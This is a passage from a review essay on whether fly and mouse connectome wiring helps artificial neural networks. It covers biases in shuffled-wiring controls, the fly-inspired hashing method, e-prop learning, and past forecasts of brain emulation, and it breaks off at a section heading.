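The ordinary networks did better in every comparison. A network wired like the fly's motion circuit and trained to detect motion cut the error by about 6% compared with always answering "no motion". A convolutional network with the same number of adjustable numbers cut it by 9%, and the largest convolutional network cut it by 15%. If anything, the comparison favours the fly network, because it may have seen some of the test clips in training. LeNet, a small network from the 1990s, used fewer than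 81,000 adjustable numbers on the digits, while the larval network needed about 340,000 for its input and output alone. The mouse model's loss is easier to explain, because it was learning four other tasks with the same synapses.

The walking study was the only one in which the real wiring beat both a rewired control and a working ordinary network. It won by a few degrees, on a task it was learning from an ordinary network that had already mastered it. Cho and colleagues found much larger gaps, of 17 to 25 points, but their tasks are very small for a network of that size. In the addition task, the network had about 7,000 adjustable strengths for every training example and still made mistakes. A circuit of about 35 logic gates can add numbers of this size perfectly.

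The weak claim therefore looks true for some tasks and false for others, and the evidence for it so far comes from problems that AI solved long ago. A head start could still be valuable if it persisted in larger networks on harder problems, or if it greatly reduced the data they needed, but these studies don't show whether it would do either.

Li and colleagues' FlyVision is the fly-inspired network that comes closest to ordinary ones on a hard problem. Its design follows the general organisation of the fly's visual system, such as parallel pathways for brightening and darkening and repeated loops of processing, but not the neuron-by-neuron wiring diagram. It learns the rest. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of photographs, the large version of FlyVision scored 66.3%, compared with 69.3% for ResNet18. This version had a third as many adjustable numbers as ResNet18 but needed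 about four times as much arithmetic per picture.

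## Whether comparisons with shuffled wiring are fair

Much of the evidence that copied wiring matters comes from networks with real wiring scoring higher than shuffled versions of themselves. This comparison can be unfair even when both networks run with identical settings, because those settings may have been tuned for the real wiring. Modellers have to choose the values that a connectome leaves out, such as how excitable each type of neuron is. They often adjust these values until the model with the real wiring performs the task, then use the same values for the shuffled network.

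Suppose a model has one unmeasured setting, the excitability of its neurons, and the two networks score as follows:

| Excitability | Real wiring | Shuffled wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Medium | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| High | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If a modeller adjusts excitability until the real wiring works, then tests the shuffled wiring at the same low setting, the real wiring scores 0.3 higher. Tuning each network separately gives a tie at 0.9. If recordings show that excitability in living flies is medium or high, the real wiring's best realistic score is 0.7, which is 0.2 below the shuffled wiring's.

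### Three ways to choose the settings

In *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Yeyuan Liu of the University of Virginia compares three protocols, which correspond to the three answers above:

1. Shared settings. The modeller keeps the settings at which the real wiring performs the task, runs both networks with them, and averages the difference in score. Liu describes this as current practice.
2. Separate tuning. The modeller looks for the best settings for each network and compares the two results. Liu averages the five best settings for each.
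3. Separate tuning within measured physiology. The modeller does the same but considers only settings that agree with independent recordings from the animal.

An engineer who wants to know whether a fly's wiring is worth copying should prefer separate tuning, because software doesn't need realistic neurons. Someone who wants to know whether the wiring explains what a fly does needs the third protocol. But tuning a part as flexible as the trained decoder in *The digital sphinx* can hide differences between wirings.

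### How a false advantage arises

Liu shows that shared settings can favour the real wiring even when it is no better than the shuffled wiring. Suppose modellers select settings by the real network's score, and the scores of two equally good networks follow bell curves. The expected false advantage is then

$$\sigma(1-\rho)\lambda$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores across settings, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two networks' scores at the same settings. The number $\lambda$ is how many standard deviations the selected settings lie above the average, and it depends only on the fraction of settings the modellers keep.

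If $\sigma$ is 0.10, $\rho$ is 0.5 and the modellers keep the best 10% of settings, $\lambda$ is about 1.755. At the settings they keep, the real network scores about 0.176 above its own average, while the shuffled network gains half as much, 0.088. The real wiring therefore appears better by about 0.09, although the networks are equally good. Keeping the best 45% of settings would cut this false advantage to about 0.04, and tuning each network separately would remove it on average.

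Modellers often choose settings by whether the model shows some behaviour rather than by its final score, which could bias the comparison for or against the real wiring. Liu measured this bias with placebos, labelling one shuffled network "real" and comparing it with others shuffled in the same way. Any consistent advantage for the "real" network therefore had to come from the protocol.

| Placebo | Settings kept | False advantage | Predicted by theory |
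|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom body, four kinds of shuffle | 44–46% | 0.015–0.017 | 0.019–0.022 |
| Compass, one set of connections shuffled | 14% | 0.086 | 0.082 |
| Compass, inhibitory outputs shuffled | 10% | 0.184 | 0.147 |

The bias favoured the "real" network for all six kinds of shuffle, though for one the margin of error included zero. It was largest where the fewest settings passed.

The third protocol has a weakness too. Liu tested it on invented scores in which the real wiring was worse by 0.045 within the allowed settings. The measured difference averaged only −0.004, and individual runs ranged from −0.027 to 0.018. Liu therefore uses the protocol to judge which wiring is better, but not by how much, and even that judgment can be uncertain when the effect is small.

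### Three fly circuits

Liu applied the protocols to models of the mushroom body, the compass and the motion-detecting part of the visual system. The table shows the real wiring's advantage in four of the comparisons. No suitable recordings were available to restrict the compass model's settings.

| What Liu shuffled | Shared settings | Separate tuning | Within measured physiology |
|---|---|---|---|
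| Reward and punishment dopamine connections | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| Which Kenyon cell has which outputs | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| The whole compass circuit | +0.72 | +0.61 | no data |
| The compass's inhibitory outputs | +0.42 | +0.13 | no data |

The mushroom-body model learns 60 odours one after another, each randomly paired with reward or punishment, and is then scored on its accuracy across all 60. In flies, largely separate groups of dopamine neurons signal reward and punishment. Liu tested the model with 200 combinations of values for seven unmeasured quantities. Mixing up the dopamine neurons' connections harmed learning under every protocol, and the real wiring was never clearly worse at any setting.

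The result for the Kenyon cells' outputs reversed because it depends on one unmeasured number, the share of active Kenyon cells that belong to a subtype called α′β′ (alpha-prime/beta-prime). About 18% of all Kenyon cells are α′β′ cells. In this model, their outputs are less useful than average, so the real wiring does worse when they make up more of the active cells. Shuffling mixes the outputs of all the subtypes, so the shuffled network's score hardly depends on which subtype is active. Adjusting the model until it learns therefore selects settings with few active α′β′ cells, which favour the real wiring. But experiments suggest that these cells are the most excitable subtype, so they should make up more than 18% of the active cells. When Liu allowed only such settings, the real wiring did worse than the shuffled wiring.

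Published recordings from living flies give a more precise figure for the α′β′ share of active cells. An odour activates about 30% of the 917 α′β′ cells, 10% of the 1,771 cells of a second subtype and 7% of the 2,489 cells of a third. That is roughly 275, 177 and 174 cells, so the α′β′ share is about 44%. With shares near this value, the real wiring's accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing. It met Liu's standard for learning in only 1 of 120 settings, while two kinds of shuffled network met it in 34% and 28% of settings.

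Taken literally, this would mean that scrambling a fly's mushroom body could improve its memory. The model is much more likely to be wrong, since living flies learn odours with this wiring. It may lack a form of inhibition that affects the subtypes differently, or it may represent the α′β′ cells' outputs incorrectly. Liu also suggests that the learning task may not match the conditions of the recordings. Until someone fixes the model, the comparison can't show whether this part of the wiring helps a fly learn. Adjusting the settings until the model learned had hidden the problem, because it avoided the realistic settings where the model fails.

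The compass result is much stronger. The model has to hold a direction after the cue disappears, which requires a patch of activity to stay in place on a ring of neurons. The real circuit kept the patch in place in 42% of 400 settings, while fully rewired circuits never did. Shuffling only the inhibitory outputs did less harm, and using the same settings for the real and shuffled circuits made that harm look about three times as large as it was.

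For motion detection, Liu used the trained networks of Lappalainen and colleagues and, as a control, a connectome rotated by 180 degrees. The rotated network does the same computation on an upside-down picture, so with a suitable readout its error would be only about 0.07 above the original's 5.25. With the original's settings and readout, its error was 7.01, which is worse than always answering "no motion" (5.77) or using a network whose connections Liu had scrambled in space (5.74). The rotated network did worse than the scrambled one in all 50 trained versions. After 20,000 steps of retraining from the original's settings, it still had the higher error, at 5.60 against 5.47. Using the original's settings for both networks therefore reversed their ranking, placing a nearly equivalent circuit below a damaged one.

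### The starting point and the kind of shuffle

Dhiman found a similar problem with the settings from which training starts. When both networks started with settings already trained on the fly's wiring, the real network had an error of 0.514 after five training steps, compared with 0.698 for the random network. When both started with the same random settings, the random network's error was lower by 0.002.

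The real network's apparent advantage of needing less activity also disappeared when a rewired control replaced the random network. But Dhiman made this control with only 250,000 swaps among 1.5 million connections. Each swap changes two connections, so at least two-thirds of the original wiring survived, which could explain why the networks behaved alike. The result about the starting point doesn't have this weakness, because the first random network kept almost nothing of the fly's wiring. Neither test shows which network would be better after full training.

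Shuffling can also give the control network an advantage. Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, evolved simulated animals that search for food, wired with either a compressed fly connectome or shuffled versions of it. Each wiring was tuned separately over 600 generations of evolution. The shuffled networks finished about 0.2 fitness points ahead. In the connectome, 0.012% of the smell neurons' output goes directly to descending neurons. Shuffling raised this to almost 11%, which gave the animals a shortcut from smell to movement.

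When Park shuffled only the interior of the network and left the sensory and motor connections intact, the average difference was too small to matter. Adding shortcuts to the real connectome raised its fitness by 0.44. The first result therefore came from a side effect of shuffling, and the corrected comparison gives no evidence that the fly's interior wiring was a better starting point for evolution than shuffled wiring.

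Shuffling connection strengths has side effects. *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues, 2026) studied networks based on human brain scans, with only their outputs trained. Moving the same strengths to different connections changed how strongly the whole network responded, even after the usual rescaling. According to Liu's summary, the placement of strengths accounted for 28 to 75% of the reported advantage of networks based on adult brains, depending on the control. Networks based on newborn brains kept an advantage from wiring alone, but an artificial "small-world" network, with mostly local connections and a few long ones, did just as well.

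### Random networks that do as well

In *The structure dilemma in biological and artificial neural networks*, Pircher and colleagues (2021) trained networks based on worm wiring and human brain scans to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The worm network reached 93% accuracy on the digits, but a randomly connected network with the same number of neurons did about equally well. The group concluded that biological structure did not improve learning. This is good evidence against a general advantage from worm wiring, but weak evidence about whether the wiring helps the worm. The experiment fed scrambled pictures into the network's sensory neurons and chose at random which neurons were inhibitory, so it discarded much of what might make the wiring useful to the animal.

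McAllister, Houghton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-random brain connectome wiring enables robust and efficient neural network function*, tested networks based on parts of the fly connectome on eight cognitive tasks. According to Cho and colleagues, the fly networks generally had scores comparable to random networks' scores. But the fly networks were more robust to losing neurons and to changes in their settings. A network that tolerates poor settings will look better in any comparison that uses a single arbitrary setting, even if both networks have the same best score.

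That tolerance is an advantage, since finding good settings takes time. But McAllister and colleagues showed that an unusually large amount of self-connection in the fly networks was enough to explain it. Engineers could add self-connections to a random network, so the tolerance doesn't necessarily require a connectome.

### A second map of the same fly

Even the "real" wiring depends on how researchers reconstruct it. *Reconstruction Differences Rival Individual Differences in the Fly Compass Connectome* (Yad and Nabila, 2026) compares nine versions of the compass circuit. Four came from different flies, and the other five came from reprocessing the same data with different filters, corrections or synapse-detecting software. On the paper's main measure, two reconstructions of one fly made with different synapse-detecting software differed about 80% as much as the two most similar flies did.

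Yad and Nabila then trained networks on each fly's wiring to remember a direction. The networks were accurate to within 0.3 to 1.6 degrees, but when they changed all the connection strengths by 1%, the error rose to between 10 and 28 degrees. A network can hold a direction without input only if its activity neither grows nor fades. If the activity shrank by 1% at every step, only two-thirds would remain after 40 steps. Training had balanced the activity almost perfectly, but only for one exact set of connection strengths.

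When the researchers transferred a network's trained settings to another fly's wiring, the typical error was 82 to 92 degrees, compared with 90 for guessing. Settings trained on one fly also failed on a version of the same fly's wiring that included more of its weak connections. In networks trained with noise, readjusting about 30 numbers, one for each cell type, largely corrected the errors caused by filtering weak connections differently. It did not correct the errors caused by new synapse-detecting software or a different fly.

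If a trained model can fail on a second map of the same animal, its failure on shuffled wiring under the same settings is very weak evidence that the original wiring was special. Networks trained on shuffled compass wiring were just as sensitive, so this problem isn't limited to real wiring. Living flies' compasses drift gradually in darkness, so the trained networks' near-perfect balance may come from the training method.

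The study also limits what we can conclude from Liu's compass result. In earlier work, Yad trained the gains of the compass neurons, and the network with the real wiring remembered directions better than 24 of 30 rewired controls, too few to establish an advantage. Shuffled networks could do the task, although they stored directions on a distorted loop instead of a round ring. The fly's layout may therefore be necessary for its particular mechanism but not for remembering a direction.

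### Which positive results are affected

The sugar test of Shiu and colleagues is the clearest case of shared settings. They ran their shuffled networks with the synapse strength they had chosen to make the real network respond. Stronger synapses might have made the shuffled networks respond to sugar, though perhaps to bitter tastes as well. A fairer test would search for a strength at which a shuffled network responds correctly to both sugar and bitter tastes. The group's successful predictions about living flies don't have this problem, because the evidence for them comes from experiments on flies rather than comparisons with shuffled networks.

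Selection is much less of a concern for the navigation result of Minnick and colleagues, who took every setting from that earlier model and so didn't choose settings for success at finding odours. Selection can hardly explain a gap as large as 95% against 18%. But the settings include the synapse strength that Shiu and colleagues had chosen for a real fly's wiring, and nobody looked for a strength that suited the rewired networks.

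Fixed settings can also favour one wiring by accident. In one version of Liu's mushroom-body model, all the Kenyon cells competed on equal terms, and only 2 to 8% of the active cells were α′β′. This put the model in the range where the real wiring performs better, without deliberate tuning. Minnick and colleagues' unmodified network, which produced the 95% and 18% scores, also had unrealistic Kenyon-cell activity. A useful next step would be to repeat the full comparison with realistic activity.

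Cho and colleagues avoided both of Dhiman's problems. They trained every network from random strengths, and their rewired controls kept only about 0.6% of the original connections. However, they fixed the learning rate and other training choices for the language task beforehand instead of tuning them for each wiring. With the correlation and selection in the example above, the bias in Liu's formula would explain the whole 17-point gap only if scores varied by about 20 points across settings. That is a lot, but the dense network failed under the same training choices, so those choices can have a large effect. The advantage is probably real, though its size is less certain.

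Jin and colleagues also report that sensory, central and motor neurons in their walking network developed clearly different patterns of activity when the network used the fly's wiring. They attribute these patterns to the biological wiring. Their random control had the same total numbers of neurons and connections but did not preserve how many connections each neuron has, so this simpler property might explain the patterns.

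These criticisms also apply to negative results. Correig-Fraga and colleagues' freely shuffled networks succeeded at vision, but, like Park's first result, this may tell us more about shortcuts than about the quality of the fly's wiring.

### What a sound comparison requires

Researchers should give every network the same number of tuning trials, the same kind of random start and the same amount of training. They should also report results over a range of settings, because a single average can hide that one wiring is best at a few settings while another is more dependable. *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing* (2026) does this for the worm, running the real wiring and its controls with the same 96 combinations of settings.

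Claims about the animal also require settings that agree with recordings, and the model with the real wiring has to perform the task at those settings. If it doesn't, the next step is to fix the model. Liu's analysis can identify which measurement is worth making. In the mushroom-body model, it was enough to know whether α′β′ cells make up less than about 15% of the active cells or more than about 22%.

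Researchers should build the shuffled controls as carefully as the real network. Shuffling that breaks one feature at a time is more informative than scrambling everything, and researchers should check whether the shuffling has created shortcuts or changed the network's overall response. Bertamini and colleagues recommend averaging over at least 25 shuffles. Researchers can also use placebos to measure the method's bias, and a second reconstruction to test whether the result depends on one map. For claims about AI, the comparison should also include a well-tuned ordinary network and an artificial one with the same general statistics as the brain.

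Meeting these requirements can be difficult even for a well-studied model. Liu tried to retrain the fly's motion network from scratch, which would have allowed a fair comparison with shuffled versions. After 250,000 steps, the network with the real wiring had an error of 5.59, higher than that of most published networks, so Liu left the comparison for future work.

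## What working AI has taken from brain simulation

An engineer could ignore the disputes about shuffled wiring if a method copied from a brain already beat the standard ones. The brain-inspired methods that come closest to beating them use principles taken from brains rather than copied wiring.

A borrowed principle is a computation that researchers have found or suspect in a nervous system and that an engineer can write down without a map of the neurons, such as "keep only the most active 5% of cells." Copied structure is the specific pattern of connections in a real animal's nervous system (its connectome). A method that works just as well with random or learned connections doesn't need the connectome.

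Three cases are well documented: a search method, a way of representing words, and a learning rule. None came from running a simulated brain or a rebuilt piece of tissue.

### A search method from the fly's sense of smell

Similarity search means finding the stored items most like a given one, such as the 100 images on the web that look most like a photo of an elephant. Comparing the photo with every image would take too long, so engineers reduce each item to a short code, or hash, designed so that similar items tend to get similar codes. The usual method multiplies the numbers that describe an item by several lists of random numbers and keeps the total for each list.

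Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha (2017), in *A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem*, argued that the fly's smell circuit solves the same problem differently. A fly that has learned to avoid an odour should also avoid a slightly different version of it, so similar odours should activate similar sets of neurons. The circuit works in three steps:

1. About 50 types of receptor respond to the odour, and the next neurons even out the overall level, so that a strong smell and a weak one of the same kind look alike.
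2. The signals spread from 50 channels to about 2,000 Kenyon cells. Each cell adds up the input from about six channels, apparently chosen at random.
3. An inhibitory neuron silences all but the most active 5% of the Kenyon cells. The cells that are still firing make up the code.

In software, the last two steps are

$$y_i = \sum_j M_{ji}\,x_j, \qquad h_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

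Here $x_j$ is the item's $j$-th number, $M_{ji}$ is 1 if cell $i$ receives that number and 0 if it doesn't, and $k$ is how many cells stay active. Suppose items have four numbers, each of six cells adds up two of them, and the two most active cells form the code:

| Numbers the cell adds | Item A: 9, 1, 8, 2 | Item B: 8, 1, 9, 2 | Item C: 1, 9, 2, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 10 | 9 | 10 |
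| 1st and 3rd | **17** | **17** | 3 |
| 1st and 4th | **11** | 10 | 9 |
| 2nd and 3rd | 9 | 10 | **11** |
| 2nd and 4th | 3 | 3 | **17** |
| 3rd and 4th | 10 | **11** | 10 |

A and B are similar, and their codes share an active cell. C shares none with either.

Dasgupta and colleagues tested the fly hash on 10,000 items from each of three standard datasets, two of images and one of words. They scored how well the 200 items it returned for each query matched the 200 closest items. With four active cells, the fly hash scored 44.8% on handwritten digits, compared with 16.0% for the usual method. Its advantage was smaller for longer codes.

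In one test, the group gave both methods the same amount of arithmetic, and the fly hash won. On one image collection it scored 32.4%, compared with 17.7% for a version that chose its four cells at random, which is effectively the usual method. But the 44.8% came from a larger network, which does about 98 times as much arithmetic as the method it beat, according to *A Connectome Test of the Fly Hashing Algorithm* (Senge, 2026). When Senge allowed the usual method as much arithmetic as the larger network, the usual method won on every dataset. The fly hash does get more out of each active cell. That could be valuable on hardware whose resource use depends mainly on the number of active cells, but Senge didn't test it on such hardware.

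The first version of the fly hash also produced too many different codes for fast search. Search programs save time by sorting items with the same code into bins, but the fly hash gave a million images about 860,000 different codes, so most images shared a bin with few or no others. Navlakha, one of the hash's inventors, and Sharma wrote in *Improving Similarity Search with High-dimensional Locality-sensitive Hashing* (2018) that the original was "unusable in practice" without a way around this. They added a second, shorter code for finding candidates and kept the long one for ranking them.

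Replacing the random connections with ones learned from the data brought a bigger improvement. Ryali, Hopfield and colleagues did this in *Bio-Inspired Hashing for Unsupervised Similarity Search* (2020) and called the method BioHash. They counted two images as similar if both showed the same digit, so their scores aren't comparable with the 2017 figures.

| Method | Connections | Score with code length 4 | Score with code length 16 |
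|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | random | 13.8% | 20.3% |
| Fly hash | random | 20.0% | 26.3% |
| Iterative quantization, a standard method | learned | 28.5% | 41.2% |
| BioHash | learned | 49.3% | 54.9% |

The original fly hash therefore outperforms the usual random method but does worse than a standard method that learns. BioHash outperforms both methods, but its connections are no longer based on measurements from flies.

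It is less clear whether anyone relies on these methods outside research. The Salk Institute's promotional sheet *Brain Inspired Algorithms for Improving Similarity Search* (2018) mentions a patent application and advertises searches that are 50 to 100% more accurate. The application shows that the institute saw commercial potential, but not that it found customers. Researchers have continued to develop the idea. *Approximate Vector Set Search Inspired by Fly Olfactory Neural System* (2024), for example, extends it to searches for whole sets of items.

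### The same method with a real fly's wiring

The 2017 method used random connections because nobody had yet mapped the real ones in full. Senge replaced the random connections with real ones from seven brain hemispheres of four flies.

The real wiring did slightly worse than rewired controls in 134 of 168 combinations of hemisphere, dataset and code length, with a median difference of 1.6%. Senge counted every combination, so the result doesn't come from picking favourable settings. The difference is too small to matter much, and on odours it largely disappeared when Senge estimated missing measurements instead of setting them to zero. But the real wiring showed no sign of an advantage, and Senge concludes that a fly hash "needs no connectome data".

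The real circuit is also wired unevenly, which makes the search worse. Some odour channels reach about 17 times as many Kenyon cells as others. Giving every channel the same number of cells, without adding connections, improved retrieval by about 4 to 6% on average in every hemisphere. The unevenness may help a living fly in another way, perhaps by devoting more cells to food smells.

### Word representations

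In *Can a Fruit Fly Learn Word Embeddings?*, Liang, Ryali and colleagues (2021) applied the circuit to language. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. Programs learn embeddings based on which words occur near each other.

The fly version has two blocks of 20,000 inputs, one for the word being learned and one for its neighbours. For "Apple stock rises", the program switches on "stock" in the first block and "apple" and "rises" in the second. Of 400 simulated Kenyon cells, only the one whose connections best match the input learns, by shifting those connections toward the input, with rare words counting for more. After training, the most active cells form the word's code.

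The table compares the results with two older kinds of embedding, GloVe and word2vec, and with BERT, an early transformer. The first two rows show correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100, and the other rows show the percentage correct.

| Test | Fly network | GloVe | word2vec | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity (WS353) | 63.7 | 64.0 | 66.5 | not tested |
| Word similarity (MEN) | 56.6 | 69.5 | 75.5 | not tested |
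| Does a word mean the same in two sentences? | 57.7 | 54.9 | 51.3 | 61.2 |
| Sorting posts into 20 topics | 78.2 | 77.9 | 77.3 | 78.6 |
| Is a film review positive? | 77.1 | 78.3 | 80.7 | 90.8 |

These are respectable scores for binary codes, which use about 3% as much memory as ordinary embeddings of the same length. But the network scored well below BERT on film reviews, and BERT is now very old technology.

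Liang and colleagues emphasise how little computing it takes to train the fly network, a couple of hours compared with four days on specialised chips for BERT. But BERT learned from about 40 times as much text. GloVe is a fairer comparison because the group trained it on the same text as the fly network. GloVe took about 10 hours on 16 processor threads, and the fly network took about 25 minutes on 44 processor cores for each pass through the text. If a thread counts as a core, three passes, which gave most of the accuracy, used about a third as much processor time as GloVe. The 15 passes behind the published scores used more than GloVe.

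The network also keeps little from the fly beyond the competition that leaves only a few cells active. A fly has far more Kenyon cells than input channels, while this network has a hundred times fewer Kenyon cells than input channels. Its connections are learned, and Liang and colleagues explain that they wanted to build a useful system rather than mimic every detail. If all words were equally common, the method would reduce to a version of k-means, a standard way of sorting data into clusters.

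### E-prop, a learning rule for spiking networks

In a recurrent network, signals travel in loops, so a connection can affect the output long after a signal passes through it. The standard training method, backpropagation through time, stores the state of every neuron at every time step and then works backwards from the error. A brain is unlikely to do this, and the method needs too much storage for chips with artificial spiking neurons.

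Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020), in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*, found a way to do most of the calculation while the network runs. They proved that the effect of a connection's strength on the error can be written as

$$\frac{dE}{dW_{ji}} = \sum_t L_j^t\, e_{ji}^t$$

$E$ is the error, and $W_{ji}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$. The eligibility trace $e_{ji}^t$ is a running record, kept at the connection, of how much that connection has contributed to neuron $j$'s firing. The learning signal $L_j^t$ measures how a spike from neuron $j$ at time $t$ changes the error. Its exact value depends on the spike's later effects through other neurons, which aren't yet known at time $t$, so e-prop approximates it from the current error at the network's outputs. Brains have plausible counterparts of the trace and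 the learning signal, in molecules that linger at synapses and in signals such as dopamine, respectively.

One test of e-prop imitated an experiment in which rodents see cues on their left and right and must later turn toward the side that had more. The learning signal stayed at zero until more than a second after the last cue. A trace with a time constant of 20 milliseconds would have vanished by then. But some of the simulated neurons became harder to excite after firing and recovered slowly, and their traces lasted as long as the recovery did. With a recovery time constant of 2 seconds, about 59% of a trace would remain after 1,050 milliseconds. E-prop learned the task a little more slowly than backpropagation through time, which itself failed when the network lacked these slowly recovering neurons.

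E-prop also came close to backpropagation through time at recognising speech sounds from 630 speakers. In the Atari game Fishing Derby, it matched the scores of established methods for training ordinary recurrent networks. But when the group put extra layers between the recurrent network and the output, one main version of e-prop could no longer learn the cue task, while backpropagation still could. *A Scalable Hybrid Training Approach for Recurrent Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) explains that e-prop tracks a connection's effects within the receiving neuron but ignores those that pass through other neurons in the same layer. In exchange, it can train on inputs of any length, because it doesn't have to store the network's past activity.

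The e-prop learning rule has links to the Human Brain Project, whose original proposal didn't mention AI. Pipa and colleagues name it as a notable example of the learning rules that the project's SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS machines could support. *E-prop on SpiNNaker 2* describes a version for the newer SpiNNaker chip, and *Rapid learning with phase-change memory-based in-memory computing through learning-to-learn* uses a variant to teach a robot arm a movement from a single example. In November 2026, *Local credit assignment through short-term synaptic states in spiking networks* extended the rule to networks whose synapses change briefly with use.

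The learning rule that Bellec and colleagues developed is a real contribution to research on spiking networks, but it owes little to copying the brain. They started from the mathematics of ordinary training and worked out which parts of it a neuron could do with signals known to exist in brains. Nobody has shown that brains learn this way. The rule also doesn't depend on spikes, since *Diffusion of Neuromodulators for Temporal Credit Assignment* (2026) notes that Murray independently proposed an equivalent rule for networks without them.

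### Understanding came first

In all three cases, researchers had an explicit account of a useful computation before they built anything. Charles Stevens, a co-inventor of the fly hash, said in a Salk Institute news release (2017) that the goal was to understand the brain "well enough that we can adapt its methods to improve machine computation". Spaun's designers also started with an account of the computation. This fits Bostrom's version of the hybrid path, in which programmers borrow principles, but it doesn't support the idea that builders can copy a circuit first and understand it later.

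The leading AI systems of 2026 do not appear to use measured brain wiring. In October 2026, Cho and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts to use fly wiring for image classification, chess, simulated walking and robot navigation, all in research models. Companies reveal little about their newest designs, so outsiders can't rule it out completely. But a company would have little reason to try it, because trained connectome networks have rarely beaten ordinary ones.

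### The argument from energy

The best argument that neuroscience could still matter to AI concerns energy. In *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks*, Korcsak-Gorzo, Espinoza Valverde and colleagues (2025) point out that AI's energy demand is rising, while the brain is highly efficient. One reason for the brain's efficiency is that neurons are silent most of the time. A typical neuron in human cortex fires about three times a second, so a simulation with steps of 0.1 milliseconds goes through about 3,000 steps between one spike and the next. Most of the computation is therefore wasted if a program updates every synapse at every step. The group rewrote the e-prop learning rule so that a synapse updates only when a spike arrives. The new version learned as well as the original on two test tasks and ran efficiently in networks of up to 2 million neurons.

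A sceptic could reply that this is a saving compared with other simulations of spiking neurons, not with ordinary AI. Ordinary networks update all their units together, which suits the matrix multiplication that AI chips do very fast. *Traces Propagation* (2025) still credits backpropagation through time with state-of-the-art results, and a rule that learns more slowly may need enough extra training to cancel what it saves on each update. Settling the question would require training a spiking network and an ordinary one to the same standard on a useful task and measuring the electricity each used. Even if the spiking network used less, engineers would be borrowing sparse activity from the brain, and they don't need a connectome for that.

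## Cost, missing measurements and past forecasts

Engineers can't yet copy a mammal's brain wiring because nobody has mapped a whole mammalian brain. People have been forecasting working copies of such brains since at least 2009, and several of the predicted dates have passed.

| Forecast | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Markram, 2009: on building a human brain, "we can do it in 10 years" | 2019 | Missed |
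| Modha, 2009: a human-scale simulation at close to real time | 2019 | Human number of neurons reached in 2012, but 1,542 times slower than real time |
| Human Brain Project, 2013: six computing platforms | 2023 | Largely delivered, through EBRAINS |
| Human Brain Project, 2013: "ultimately" emulate the brain's computational capabilities | No date | Not achieved |
| Eon Systems, 2026: emulate a mouse brain within two years | About March 2028 | Pending |

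The forecasts about tools and machines were more accurate than those about brains. Modha could extrapolate from decades of steady growth in computer speed. Markram had no such trend for the harder part of his forecast, because nobody had yet built even a small simulated brain that behaved like the original.

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap listed its milestones in order but without dates, so they can't be overdue. One was an adequate simulation of an animal's body, which researchers have more or less achieved for the fly. Another was finding out how much detail an emulation needs, which Zanichelli and colleagues still call a central, unresolved question. Two others were a complete inventory of one nervous system, including the electrical properties of its cells, and an automated process that turns a tissue sample into a simulation. Nobody has achieved either, even for the worm. The later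 milestones were emulations of a worm, an insect that can learn, a mouse and finally a human. Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing simulations from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all of them.

The forecast for a mouse is the only one still open. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years. *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*, an apparent draft of Eon's home page, says that the company has scanned 1.81 cubic millimetres of mouse brain and is scanning another each month, "and accelerating". A mouse brain is 420 to 460 cubic millimetres, so a full scan at that rate would take more than 35 years. To finish scanning in two years, Eon would have to average about 18 cubic millimetres a month, which would leave no time to trace the neurons or build the model.

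Eon could buy more microscopes, so the scanning rate alone doesn't rule the plan out. But Zanichelli and colleagues recommend validating emulations of worms, fish and flies before making large investments in mammals, and the plan skips that step. One of those colleagues, Philip Shiu, now works at Eon.

### Computing power

Computers are already almost fast enough to simulate a simplified mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a neuron as a single point or with five compartments takes 0.3 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The mouse brain's 70 million neurons would therefore need at most 280 trillion operations per second and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One top AI chip can perform that many operations but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the model would have to be spread over four to eight chips. The main difficulty would then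 be passing spikes between chips quickly enough.

Simulating neurons in more detail would take far more computing power, although the Fugaku simulation of a mouse cortex was already fast enough for many experiments. A single graphics processor can simulate an insect-sized nervous system, yet nobody has emulated a fly, so computing power is not the only obstacle.

Storing the images is a larger task than running the model. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, images of a whole mouse brain would fill about an exabyte, or a million terabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a compression method that can shrink such images by a factor of up to 128 without harming the tracing, which could reduce the total to about 8,000 terabytes.

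### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

The most complete map of any piece of mouse brain comes from MICrONS, a consortium that began in 2016 with funding from a US intelligence research agency. Princeton University's *Scientists map the half-billion connections that allow mice to see* (2025) announced the map, which covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, and contains roughly 120,000 neurons. Before preserving the brain, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living mouse, in 14 sessions of 80 minutes each. They therefore have wiring and activity from the same animal, which is very rare.

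The half-billion connections are the 523 million synapses that software detected. A wiring diagram must also show which two neurons each synapse joins, and automatic tracing makes mistakes. By January 2025, people had proofread just over 1,700 axons, equal to about 1.4% of the number of neurons in the volume. This gave more than 500,000 verified connections, roughly one for every thousand detected synapses.

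The Allen Institute is leading a five-year project to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, ten times the previous volume, with two electron microscopes that each scan with 91 beams at once. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain in the same time would take 40 to 50 such microscopes. Proofreading is a bigger problem than imaging, which is expensive but can be done by many microscopes in parallel.

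### Half an hour per neuron

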